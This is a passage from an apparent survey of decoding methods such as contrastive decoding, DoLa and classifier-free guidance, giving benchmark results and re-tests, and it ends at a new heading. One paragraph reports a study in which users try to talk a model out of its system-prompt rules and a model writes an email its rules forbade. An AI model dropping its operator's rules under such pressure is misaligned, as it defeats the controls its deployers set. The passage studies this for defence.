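The subtraction helps against repetition, which the expert model favours on its own. On the Wikipedia data, the expert gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human text −3.20, so a search for the most probable text picks the repetitive kind. After the subtraction, human text scored higher, at 0.62 against 0.21 for repetitive text. Without the cut-off, GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01. On summarisation, the method did worse than ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues argue that this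 is because a small summarisation model's most likely outputs are already good, so penalising them does harm.

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su had helped devise. Contrastive search uses only one model. To discourage repetition, it takes the few most likely next tokens and lowers the score of any whose internal representation closely resembles that of an earlier token. Four graders read pairs of continuations of 150 prompts and chose the one in each pair that seemed more likely to have been written by a human.

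| Texts | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Judges chose decoding | Judges chose search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

MAUVE, a measure of closeness to human writing, ranked the two methods in the opposite order to the human evaluators. Su and Xu suggest judging texts by diversity and coherence together, and contrastive search led on both. But their coherence score, the average log-probability of the continuation under another language model, is also unreliable, because greedy decoding got the best value while repeating itself endlessly. So the automatic scores in this literature can't show which text people would rather read, and Li and colleagues' human comparisons covered only two sampling methods.

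### Results on reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data as the amateur. Neither had instruction tuning, and both are far weaker than current models. For the word problems and for CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, the prompt contained eight worked examples, so the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at β = 0.5.

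| Task | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
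| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| Bare sums | 58.4 | 57.6 |

The method mainly helped when the model had to reason through several steps, and mainly hurt when it had to recall a fact or calculate. In 100 hand-checked GSM8K solutions, calculation errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These counts are small, but the separate test on bare sums also suggests that the method hurts calculation. When the researchers removed the worked reasoning from the prompt, the method gave no consistent gain on GSM8K. Smaller experts lost more on CommonsenseQA, with the 30-billion-parameter model falling from 66.4% to 62.8%.

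Too strong a penalty can also lower accuracy. At β = 1, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% on GSM8K, below its result with no penalty, although the same setting gave the best HellaSwag result, 88.0%.

### What the amateur sees

In most of these experiments the amateur receives the same prompt as the expert. The method therefore penalises responses that are probable under a weak model given this prompt, whereas PMI penalises responses that are probable whatever the prompt. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the expert gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the amateur gives it 0.90, and its probability without the prompt is 0.001. "Paris" then has a PMI of 6.86 but a contrastive score of only 0.05. The reverse can happen with a stock phrase such as "It depends on your circumstances". If the phrase is more probable under the expert than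 under the amateur, perhaps because the expert has had more training in caution, contrastive decoding will favour it even if it would fit many other prompts.

The two methods also treat copying from the prompt differently. A response that repeats the question has a high PMI. But small models also copy, so contrastive decoding penalises copying when the amateur has the same prompt. O'Brien and Lewis found less copying in solutions generated with contrastive decoding.

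Like the KL penalty, contrastive decoding compares two models on the same prompt. The resemblance is clear in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), where the expert is a model after post-training and the amateur is the same model before it. The difference between their predictions isolates what post-training added, and other models can learn this from the resulting text.

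Li and colleagues also describe a variant that comes closer to PMI, and used it in their main GPT-2 runs. The amateur sees only the last token of the prompt, along with the response so far. If it sees nothing of the prompt, the score of a whole response splits into two parts:

log p_expert(y|x) − log p_amateur(y) = [log p_expert(y|x) − log p_expert(y)] + [log p_expert(y) − log p_amateur(y)]

The first bracket is the expert's PMI. The second is the expert's advantage at predicting the response with no prompt, which is unrelated to specificity. This second term is zero only if the expert and amateur are the same model, and Li and colleagues note that their method is then the same as the MMI objective from dialogue research. Classifier-free guidance also runs one model with and without the prompt.

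Hiding the prompt from the amateur made little difference. Judges rated the version with the restricted amateur more coherent in 42.4% of pairs, and the version whose amateur saw the full prompt more coherent in 40.4%. The restricted amateur was still a much smaller model, so nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the gap in ability. These results are therefore weak evidence for rewarding specificity to the prompt.

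O'Brien and Lewis also used the large model as its own amateur, by giving it a prompt full of incorrect worked solutions. On GSM8K this gave 52.0% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for ordinary decoding and 56.8% with a small model as the amateur. The incorrect solutions had not weakened the large model enough, since it still solved 41.3% of the problems with them in its prompt.

### Choosing the amateur

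A useful amateur makes the same mistakes as the expert, but more often. Li and colleagues got the best text by pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur, but an even simpler amateur, which predicted each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73 because it made different kinds of mistakes. With LLaMA-65B as the expert, a fully trained amateur of 7 billion parameters reduced GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, while a checkpoint of the same amateur from about a tenth of the way through training raised accuracy to 57.0%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also found that an early checkpoint was the best amateur, in experiments with models of about 100 million parameters.

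Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, used up to three amateurs. One version subtracts the average of their log-probabilities, and another penalises a token according to the share of amateurs that rank it highly. Judges preferred the result to ordinary contrastive decoding for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons, and fluency was about even. The study used the old GPT-2 and OPT models, and its baseline may have been weak, since ordinary contrastive decoding scored 0.52 for coherence on news, well below the 0.69 that Li and colleagues reported for a very similar set-up. Subtracting an amateur that has a particular fault can also reduce that fault in the output. When one of the three amateurs had been trained on informal text, a classifier's formality score for Wikipedia-style writing rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

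A single model can supply its own amateur. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last. DoLa, a method from 2023, scores tokens by

log p_last layer(token) − log p_early layer(token)

with the same cut-off. As *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it picks the early layer anew for each token from a set of candidates. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so the subtraction should bring it out.

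Re-tests of DoLa have mostly been disappointing. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that its gains were large on the Llama 1 models its inventors used but mostly insignificant elsewhere, with slight losses on Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. Correct and incorrect answers started to gain probability at the same layer, so an earlier layer does little to help distinguish them. *PruneCD* (2025) also found the contrast with an early layer too weak on Llama 3.1 8B, and instead builds the amateur by removing eight of the model's middle layers.

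*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more varied results on five newer models. DoLa lowered GSM8K accuracy on four of them, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised the combined score for truth and informativeness for four of the models. With Llama 3.1 8B, informative answers rose from 67% to 87% and truthful ones only from 42% to 47%, so most of that gain came from fewer empty answers such as "I have no comment." The researchers then trained a small controller to apply the contrast only at some tokens, and GSM8K accuracy rose on all five models, by 0.5 to 7.2 points. The controller learns from labelled examples, so the method now requires training.

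### Re-tests on images

The harshest criticism concerns models that answer questions about pictures. These models often mention objects that aren't there, supposedly because they rely on what usually appears in such scenes. Visual contrastive decoding runs the same model on the real picture and on a noisy copy, then subtracts the noisy copy's predictions from the real picture's. Because the question stays fixed and only the picture changes, the result is closer to conditional mutual information than the expert–amateur contrast is.

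Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the method on POPE, a set of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "Yes". On one part of the test, the model LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" only 39% of the time and was right 87.1% of the time. The contrast raised these figures to 46% and 88.6%. But simply answering "Yes" whenever the two options were close gave 89.6% accuracy. On another part, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, the contrast lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

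They traced other reported gains to the cut-off, which removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one. For one picture without a phone, the model gave "No" 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The threshold was therefore 9.12%, so the cut-off removed "Yes" and sampling always returned the right answer. Used alone, the cut-off raised the accuracy of sampling from 83.8% to 85.4% on one set of questions, where the full method reached 86.6%. On two harder sets it came within 0.1 points of the full method. The contrast could account for the remaining 1.2 points on the first set, which is less than its advocates had assumed.

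Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to captions and newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 31.2% of sampled captions named an object that wasn't in the picture. The noisy-picture contrast reduced this to 28.8%, the cut-off alone to 23.5%, and greedy decoding to 22.8%. Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On LLaVA, replacing the contrast with random numbers lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

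Their explanation matters for any method that compares two inputs. Even when the model had seen the noisy picture, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the object was present. Both sides of the subtraction therefore contained that information, and much of it cancelled out. When the model wrongly answered "Yes" in POPE, the subtraction pushed it further towards "Yes" 96.5% of the time.

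The criticism of the cut-off doesn't apply to O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K result. They compared against greedy decoding, which always picks the expert's top token. That token always passes the cut-off, so the cut-off alone could not have changed any answer. When they took the majority answer from many sampled solutions, the cut-off alone again gave no benefit. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* also reports that the full method beat a version with only the cut-off.

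### The cost of a second model

O'Brien and Lewis estimated that their small amateur added 3.25% to the total computation, including the effect of slightly longer responses. Decoding can slow down much more when the models are closer in size or run one after the other. Sen and colleagues found that their method took 2.1 times as long as greedy decoding when it used one amateur, and 3.7 to 3.9 times as long when it used three. Both models must also be in memory at once. DoLa avoids the second model by contrasting layers of a single model, but Zhang and colleagues found that it still took 2% to 56% longer per token.

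The amateur can make up for its running time through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, used one small model for both drafting and subtraction. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GSM8K, they calculated a speed-up of 3.3 times over the large model alone, assuming that a pass through the small model takes a twentieth as long as one through the large model. Accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.9%. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) tested whether more drafts would pass the check if the drafting model was trained to imitate the contrastive scores. On the whole, this model did no better than one trained to imitate the expert, so the system applies the subtraction only when the large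 model checks the draft.

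## Classifier-free guidance: subtracting what the model would say without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance runs one model twice for every token, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Contrastive decoding gets most of its gains from a difference in ability between two models. Classifier-free guidance uses the same model for both predictions, so the subtraction isolates what the prompt contributes. Image generators have used the method since 2022. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) tried it on language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*.

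### From pictures to text

Diffusion models, the usual image generators of that time, turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. They often ignored part of the description that a user typed. One early remedy added a classifier, a separate model that estimated p(x|y), the probability of the description x given the unfinished picture y. Each step then pushed the picture towards a higher estimate, so that the generator drew pictures roughly in proportion to

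p(y) × p(x|y)^γ

The guidance strength γ sets how hard the classifier pushes. In 2022 the Google researchers Ho and Salimans found a way to do without it. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y) as long as the description stays the same, and with that ratio in its place the expression becomes

p(y|x)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1)

Classifier-free guidance needs only one model, which must be able to draw with or without a description. The model ignores the description at γ = 0, draws normally at γ = 1, and gives the description extra weight above 1. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says the pictures also improved because a classifier can recognise a description from a few features and ignore the rest of the picture, whereas p(y|x) has to account for all of it. Both kinds of guidance make pictures fit their descriptions better and vary less.

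Image models must learn to work without a description, which their developers arrange by leaving some descriptions out during training. A language model needs no such preparation, because it can simply start from less text. Sanchez and colleagues score each candidate w for the next token by

log p(w) + γ [log p(w|x) − log p(w)]

where both probabilities also depend on the response so far. On their standard benchmarks the unprompted run kept the last token of the prompt, so that it had something to start from. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the words that gained most from the bracket included "dragon" and "Cathedral", and those that lost most included "Queensland" and "1913".

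### The link to mutual information

Collecting the terms in log p(w) turns the formula into a familiar one:

γ log p(w|x) − (γ − 1) log p(w) = γ [log p(w|x) − λ log p(w)], with λ = (γ − 1)/γ

The expression in brackets is the penalised score that MMI-antiLM used for chatbots, and γ equals 1 + β in O'Brien and Lewis's contrastive decoding. Guidance strengths of 1.5, 2 and 3 correspond to penalty weights λ of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. As with reranking by the backward score alone, λ is always below the full PMI penalty of 1.

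The γ outside the brackets also multiplies every difference between token scores, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by γ. Sampling with γ = 1.5 at a temperature of 1 is therefore the same as applying a penalty of 1/3 and sampling at a temperature of 2/3. Greedy decoding isn't affected, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest. But when an experiment samples with and without guidance at the same nominal temperature, the guided version gets sharper sampling as well as the penalty, and sharper sampling alone can raise accuracy.

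### Guiding tokens and reweighting whole responses

Guiding every token in this way is different from reweighting whole responses to have probabilities proportional to p(y|x)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1), though the derivation by Sanchez and colleagues treats the two as the same. Guided decoding divides the scores at each step by their total so that the next-token probabilities add up to one, and that total depends on the tokens already chosen. Reweighting whole responses divides only once, by a total over all possible responses.

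The difference can be large. Suppose a model opens its answer to "How old are you?" with "Dunno" half the time and "I'm" half the time, and would do the same without the prompt. After "I'm", the prompt raises the probability of "twenty-eight" from 0.1 to 0.9, and "fine" has the remainder. At γ = 2 the two procedures give:

| Response | p(y\|x) | p(y) | Whole responses reweighted | Each token guided |
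|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dunno" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11% | 50% |
| "I'm twenty-eight" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 89% | 50% |
| "I'm fine" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The predictions with and without the prompt are the same at the first token, so guidance changes nothing there, even though "I'm" leads to a much more specific response than "Dunno". Guidance can't choose an opening based on what comes later, which limits its effect on stock replies, since they often share their first words with specific ones. Reranking doesn't have this limitation because it scores complete responses.

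Researchers have found similar problems in image generators that work token by token. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) notes that the reweighting interpretation is generally incorrect even for diffusion models, where it originated. *SoftCFG* (2025) points out that once a token is chosen, the adjustment that favoured it does not carry over to later steps, so the effect can fade over a long output.

### The first results on language models

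Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, all of them now several generations old. These are percentages of correct answers for the smallest and largest LLaMA models:

| Task | 7B, γ = 1 | 7B, γ = 1.5 | 65B, γ = 1 | 65B, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
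| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.5 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

The biggest gain came on LAMBADA, a set of passages chosen because people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. This suits guidance, which subtracts what the model would predict if it saw very little text. With guidance, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 77.9% without guidance.

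Accuracy fell for all four sizes of LLaMA on TriviaQA, BoolQ and WinoGrande. Sanchez and colleagues mention WinoGrande as an exception to the general improvement but not the other two, and they give no explanation. TriviaQA accuracy may have fallen because many of the answers are famous names, which are fairly likely even without the question, so the penalty falls on correct answers. Contrastive decoding with a small amateur similarly improved accuracy on HellaSwag and reduced it on TriviaQA.

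The programming results show how guidance affects variety among responses to one prompt. CodeGen-350M, a small model trained to write Python, attempted the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one program passed every test.

| γ | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
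| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Slight guidance made a single attempt a little more likely to succeed, but every increase in γ lowered the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. Sanchez and colleagues found many programming tasks that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it. A user who takes the first answer might accept this tradeoff, but it hurts anyone who generates many programs and tests them.

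Guidance also lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B's next-token probabilities, from 5.4 to 4.7 over about 33,000 examples. Multiplying by γ must account for some of this drop, since a lower temperature always reduces entropy. It can't account for all of the change in the predictions, because Sanchez and colleagues also saw the ranking of tokens change, which temperature alone never causes. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon had about the same entropy as the guided base model but favoured largely different tokens, so guidance does not reproduce what a model learns from instruction tuning.

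Guidance also helped when models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. More of the solutions ended in an answer that a program could read, and at low guidance strengths accuracy rose too. At high strengths the solutions still ended in a readable answer, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell.

### Negative prompts

The contrast condition doesn't have to be an empty prompt. Users of image generators often supply a negative prompt, such as "low resolution" or "bad hands", which takes the place of the missing description. For a negative prompt x⁻ the score becomes

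log p(w|x⁻) + γ [log p(w|x) − log p(w|x⁻)]

and guidance moves the prediction away from whatever the negative prompt makes likely. With a chatbot, the negative prompt can contain the same question as the real one and differ only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Everything that follows from the question alone then appears in both predictions and largely cancels. The bracket measures dependence on the user context (c) with the question held fixed, as conditional mutual information does.

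Sanchez and colleagues tried this with GPT4All, an early open chatbot. They replaced its default system prompt with one of 25 others, such as an instruction to write a sad response, and used the default as the negative prompt. Volunteers compared a guided and an ordinary response without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better answered the user. At γ = 3, they chose the guided response 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% for answering the user. At γ = 4 and above, responses became less relevant to the user's question. The 611 votes covered six values of γ, so each value received only about a hundred if the votes were evenly spread.

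One printed pair of responses shows the choice the volunteers faced. The system prompt asked for enthusiasm, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary response soberly summarized the scandal and mentioned Facebook and the 2016 US presidential election. The guided response, at γ = 5, opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the company as "essentially hacking people's brains". It followed the system prompt much better but was less informative.

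Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, applied the idea to system prompts, which contain rules that models often break. The real system prompts they studied had about five rules on average. In one test, the system prompt limits the model to writing sales emails, and a user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for an email to Tim Cook. The model should decline, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email.

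Mu and colleagues ran guidance with a negative prompt that omitted the system prompt, and added the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed its system prompts modestly better on most of the benchmarks. It improved little or not at all on S-RULES, in which users try to talk the model out of its rules. After the researchers fine-tuned the model with DPO on examples of rules followed and broken, guidance added little or nothing on any benchmark. Fine-tuning alone had already lifted the model above GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark. Mu and colleagues suspect that guidance amplifies the model's learned tendency to respect the system prompt. This would explain why guidance adds so little once training has strengthened that tendency directly.

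### Why guidance helps some prompts and harms others

Averages over a benchmark can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, looked for such effects in LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order rather than left to right. They gave it 13 tasks with checkable requirements, such as including certain keywords, keeping to a length or avoiding commas, with 200 prompts per task. They ran each prompt repeatedly, both with guidance (γ = 3) and without it.

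In every task, the model met some requirements without guidance and others only with it. Every task also had some prompts that the model failed either way and some on which guidance made it do worse.

Their analysis gives a condition for guidance to help. Take the candidates for one step, and let q(w) be the probability that the response will eventually succeed if the model chooses w now and continues without guidance. For a small amount of guidance, one step changes the probability of success by about

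(γ − 1) × Cov[log p(w|x) − log p(w), q(w)]

The covariance is positive if the candidates that the prompt favours most strongly also tend to lead to success. Suppose there are two equally probable candidates, and the prompt has made the first ten times as likely as it would otherwise be and left the second unchanged. If the first leads to success 60% of the time and the second 40%, the covariance is 0.115, so guidance with γ = 1.1 raises the success rate by about 1.15 percentage points. If the success rates are swapped, guidance lowers it by the same amount. A preference for prompt-specific tokens therefore helps only where those tokens are also more likely to lead to success, and we can't tell where that is from the model's probabilities alone. The same algebra applies to models that write from left to right.

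Where guidance helped LLaDA, most of the benefit came early. Zhou and colleagues estimated the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off for each prompt without lowering the success rate. On most tasks, the median was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation, when most blanks were usually still unfilled. Switching guidance off at each prompt's estimated point left success at most three percentage points below full guidance on all 13 tasks. On the sentiment task, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance was making results worse. The best point to switch off varied much more between prompts than between types of task. On the three tasks where the researchers compared the two approaches, using one fixed point for all prompts lowered success by 10 to 13 percentage points.

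### Removing only a supplied document

Many systems search for a document that may contain the answer and add it to the prompt. A model can still ignore the document and answer from what it learned in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA how many World Cups Argentina had won and supplied a text that listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct when its training data was collected.

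Their method, context-aware decoding, is guidance with only the document removed from the contrast. With c for the document and x for the rest of the prompt, the score is

(1 + α) log p(w|c, x) − α log p(w|x)

so α is γ − 1. They used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory. They tested the second situation with NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents researchers had altered by replacing the right answer with a random name of the same type. A response counts as correct if it gives the replacement. On this test LLaMA-30B improved from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap, which asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings, such as "Better late than" followed by "early", it improved from 25.8% to 50.6%.

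These are large gains in how often the model follows the prompt, but each additional success on NQ-Swap is a false answer that the model copied from its document. The method would work just as well for someone who had planted false information in the document.

On summaries of news articles, LLaMA-30B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with summaries that people wrote, rose from 25.8 to 31.8, and an automatic check of facts against the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8. Sharper sampling may have produced much of this gain. Shi and colleagues sampled both versions at random, so the guided one also benefited from the multiplication by 1.5. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding throughout, with the newer Llama 3 70B. On the same news collection, context-aware decoding slightly lowered ROUGE-L, from 24.9 to 24.8, and a different factual score, from 91.4 to 91.0.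 On summaries of meetings, it still raised that factual score from 76.7 to 83.9, with the largest gain when the request was for a topic the meeting had barely touched on. The choice of model could also explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Llama 3 may have seen many of the news articles in training.

### When the document agrees with the model's memory, or is no help

If a document contains the answer a model would give anyway, the model's predictions with and without the document should match, and the subtraction should change nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting Llama 3 70B's own answers into the documents for 500 questions. The table compares accuracy on these questions and on NQ-Swap.

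| Decoding | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Context-aware, adaptive α | 62.8% | 86.4% |

With a fixed α, accuracy fell by 24 points when there was no disagreement to resolve, because a document changes the probabilities of many words besides the answer. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the document, and some other name in the document has 0.01 with it and 0.0001 without it. At α = 1, the unnormalised scores are 0.9² / 0.9 = 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1 for the other name, so the other name ranks higher. The plausibility cut-off would have excluded that name, but context-aware decoding doesn't include one. In a real example from Wang and colleagues, a model using context-aware decoding was asked how many steps the CN Tower has. It named a police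 officer who had climbed them in 7 minutes and 52 seconds, which is specific to the document but doesn't answer the question.

Their remedy, AdaCAD, sets α for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The contrast is therefore strong only where the document changes the prediction a lot. AdaCAD kept less than half of the gain on contradictory documents but avoided most of the loss on the others.

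Across six sets of questions and four base models, AdaCAD averaged 2.4 points more than greedy decoding. Nearly all of this gain comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, the average gain is only about 0.2 points, and it is slightly negative for both Llama 3 models. Even with the best fixed α chosen separately for each of these five sets, the original method scored below greedy decoding on all of them with Llama 3 8B.

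Search also returns documents without the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, gave models the top search result for each question and separated the cases where it contained the answer from those where it did not. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA:

| Decoding | All questions | Answer in document | Answer not in document |
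|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 61.7% | – | – |
| Greedy, with document | 61.3% | 86.9% | 36.0% |
| Context-aware | 49.7% | 72.5% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive method of Kim and colleagues | 66.3% | 89.2% | 43.8% |

Context-aware decoding did worst in every column, including the one where the document was right. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) studied questions about pictures. It found that contrasting the model's predictions with and without one retrieved document beat most other decoding methods when the search results were good, but performance fell sharply as the results got worse.

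The adaptive method of Kim and colleagues works in the opposite direction from guidance. It measures the entropy of the next-token prediction without the document, H, and with it, H_c, and uses a strength of

γ = H / (H + H_c)

A document that makes the model more certain thus receives more weight. But this γ always lies between 0 and 1, so the method mixes the model's memory back in instead of subtracting it. The best results in the table therefore come from making responses depend less on the document than they normally would, though the method still roughly matched ordinary decoding on NQ-Swap.

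Kim and colleagues tested only base models. They expected another problem with chat models, which may begin with "According to the given context" when they have a document and answer directly when they don't. Contrasting the two would reward that opening phrase.

### Contrasting with a random source

Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used the other kind of contrast condition, a different prompt. Translation models sometimes produce fluent text that has nothing to do with the source sentence, or repeat a phrase over and over. Such output is about as likely after any other sentence, which makes it generic in the strict sense. The researchers therefore compared each source sentence X with a randomly chosen one, X′, from the same document, and scored every token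 by

log [p(w|X) − λ p(w|X′)]

with λ = 0.7. This subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, so no token can score higher than its ordinary log-probability, and an unlikely word can't win merely because it is even less likely after the other sentence. In the example above, "Paris" would score log 0.27 and the other name log 0.0099.

The tests covered 57 pairs of languages, many of them with little training data. With the M2M-100 model, the share of very bad translations (those with almost no overlap with a human translation) fell from 7.3% to 2.4%, and the share with runaway repetition fell from 9.3% to 2.0%. Averaging over three random sentences instead of using one made hardly any difference. Translations between English, French and German had no such failures without the method, and the method lowered their quality slightly, from 61.3 to 60.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap.

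The random sentence came with the same instruction about which language to translate into. The contrast therefore did not favor translations in the right language, and translations mistakenly written in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Sennrich and colleagues then added a second contrast that kept the source sentence but changed the instruction to ask for a wrong language, as in a negative prompt. Mistaken English translations dropped to 88, and very bad translations to 1.2%. Each contrast thus corrected only the kind of failure related to the difference between its two prompts. Sennrich and colleagues also suggested using random sources to reduce overly generic replies in dialogue, but did not test this.

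### Copying from private documents

A document in the prompt may be a medical record or a company's internal file. In *Characterizing Context Influence and Hallucination in Summarization*, Flemings, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much more of a document ends up in the response when guidance amplifies the document's influence. They used Llama 3 8B to generate 1,000 summaries of news articles at each of three guidance strengths. The prompt used for contrast left out only the article. They then counted the responses in which at least half of the tokens came straight from the article.

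| γ | Mostly copied, of 1,000 | ROUGE-L | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 10.3 | 69.2 |
| 1 (ordinary) | 285 | 17.4 | 85.6 |
| 1.5 | 429 | 19.2 | 87.9 |

Going from ordinary decoding to γ = 1.5 improved ROUGE-L by a tenth and increased the number of mostly copied responses by half. When the same model answered medical questions from research abstracts, it copied less often, but the same change raised the number of copied responses from 58 to 123. Weakening the document's influence almost eliminated copying but ruined the summaries.

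Neither test involved actual secrets, and people who ask for a summary want some of the text to reappear. Still, specificity and leakage are mathematically linked. Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, sets a fixed limit on how much removing someone's data can change the log-probability of any output. For a particular response, that change is the PMI between the response and the document. Apart from normalisation, guidance multiplies the PMI of each token by γ, so it increases the quantity that differential privacy limits. Flemings and colleagues also found, with an older model, that the first ten or so tokens depend most on the document. They suggest that a system could protect private text most strictly at the start of a response and less strictly later.

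### The cost of a second pass

Classifier-free guidance runs the full model twice for every token, and the second pass takes as much computation as the first. In contrastive decoding, a small amateur model adds only a few per cent. Kim and colleagues and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) both put the computation for context-aware decoding at twice that of ordinary decoding.

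That figure is right for short prompts with long responses. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) counts the tokens that the model has to process. The model processes the document only once, because the second run leaves it out. If |c|, |x| and |y| are the lengths of the document, question and response, ordinary decoding processes |c| + |x| + |y| tokens and context-aware decoding processes |c| + 2|x| + 2|y|. For a document of 2,000 tokens, a question of 30 and a response of 100, context-aware decoding processes 2,260 tokens instead of 2,130, an increase of 6%. With the same question, a document of 50 tokens and a response of 1,000, the increase is 95%. Whatever the lengths, context-aware decoding needs two passes for each new token, so the user waits longer unless the hardware can run both at once.

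Sanchez and colleagues tested whether a larger model would make better use of the extra computation by comparing guided models with unguided ones twice the size on nine tasks. They found no significant difference on five tasks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model on two. Guidance also needs less memory, since only the smaller model has to be loaded. Turning guidance off partway through a response reduces the computation. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, full guidance took 128 passes per response, while stopping at each prompt's own switching point took 84 on average and kept nearly the same success rate.

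Developers who use a model through a company's API often can't apply guidance because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such services often don't provide the logits. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that guidance is still uncommon in language model text generation. The paper's method makes the comparison during training instead, so the finished model needs only one pass per token.

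## Training a model to prefer responses that fit their own prompt

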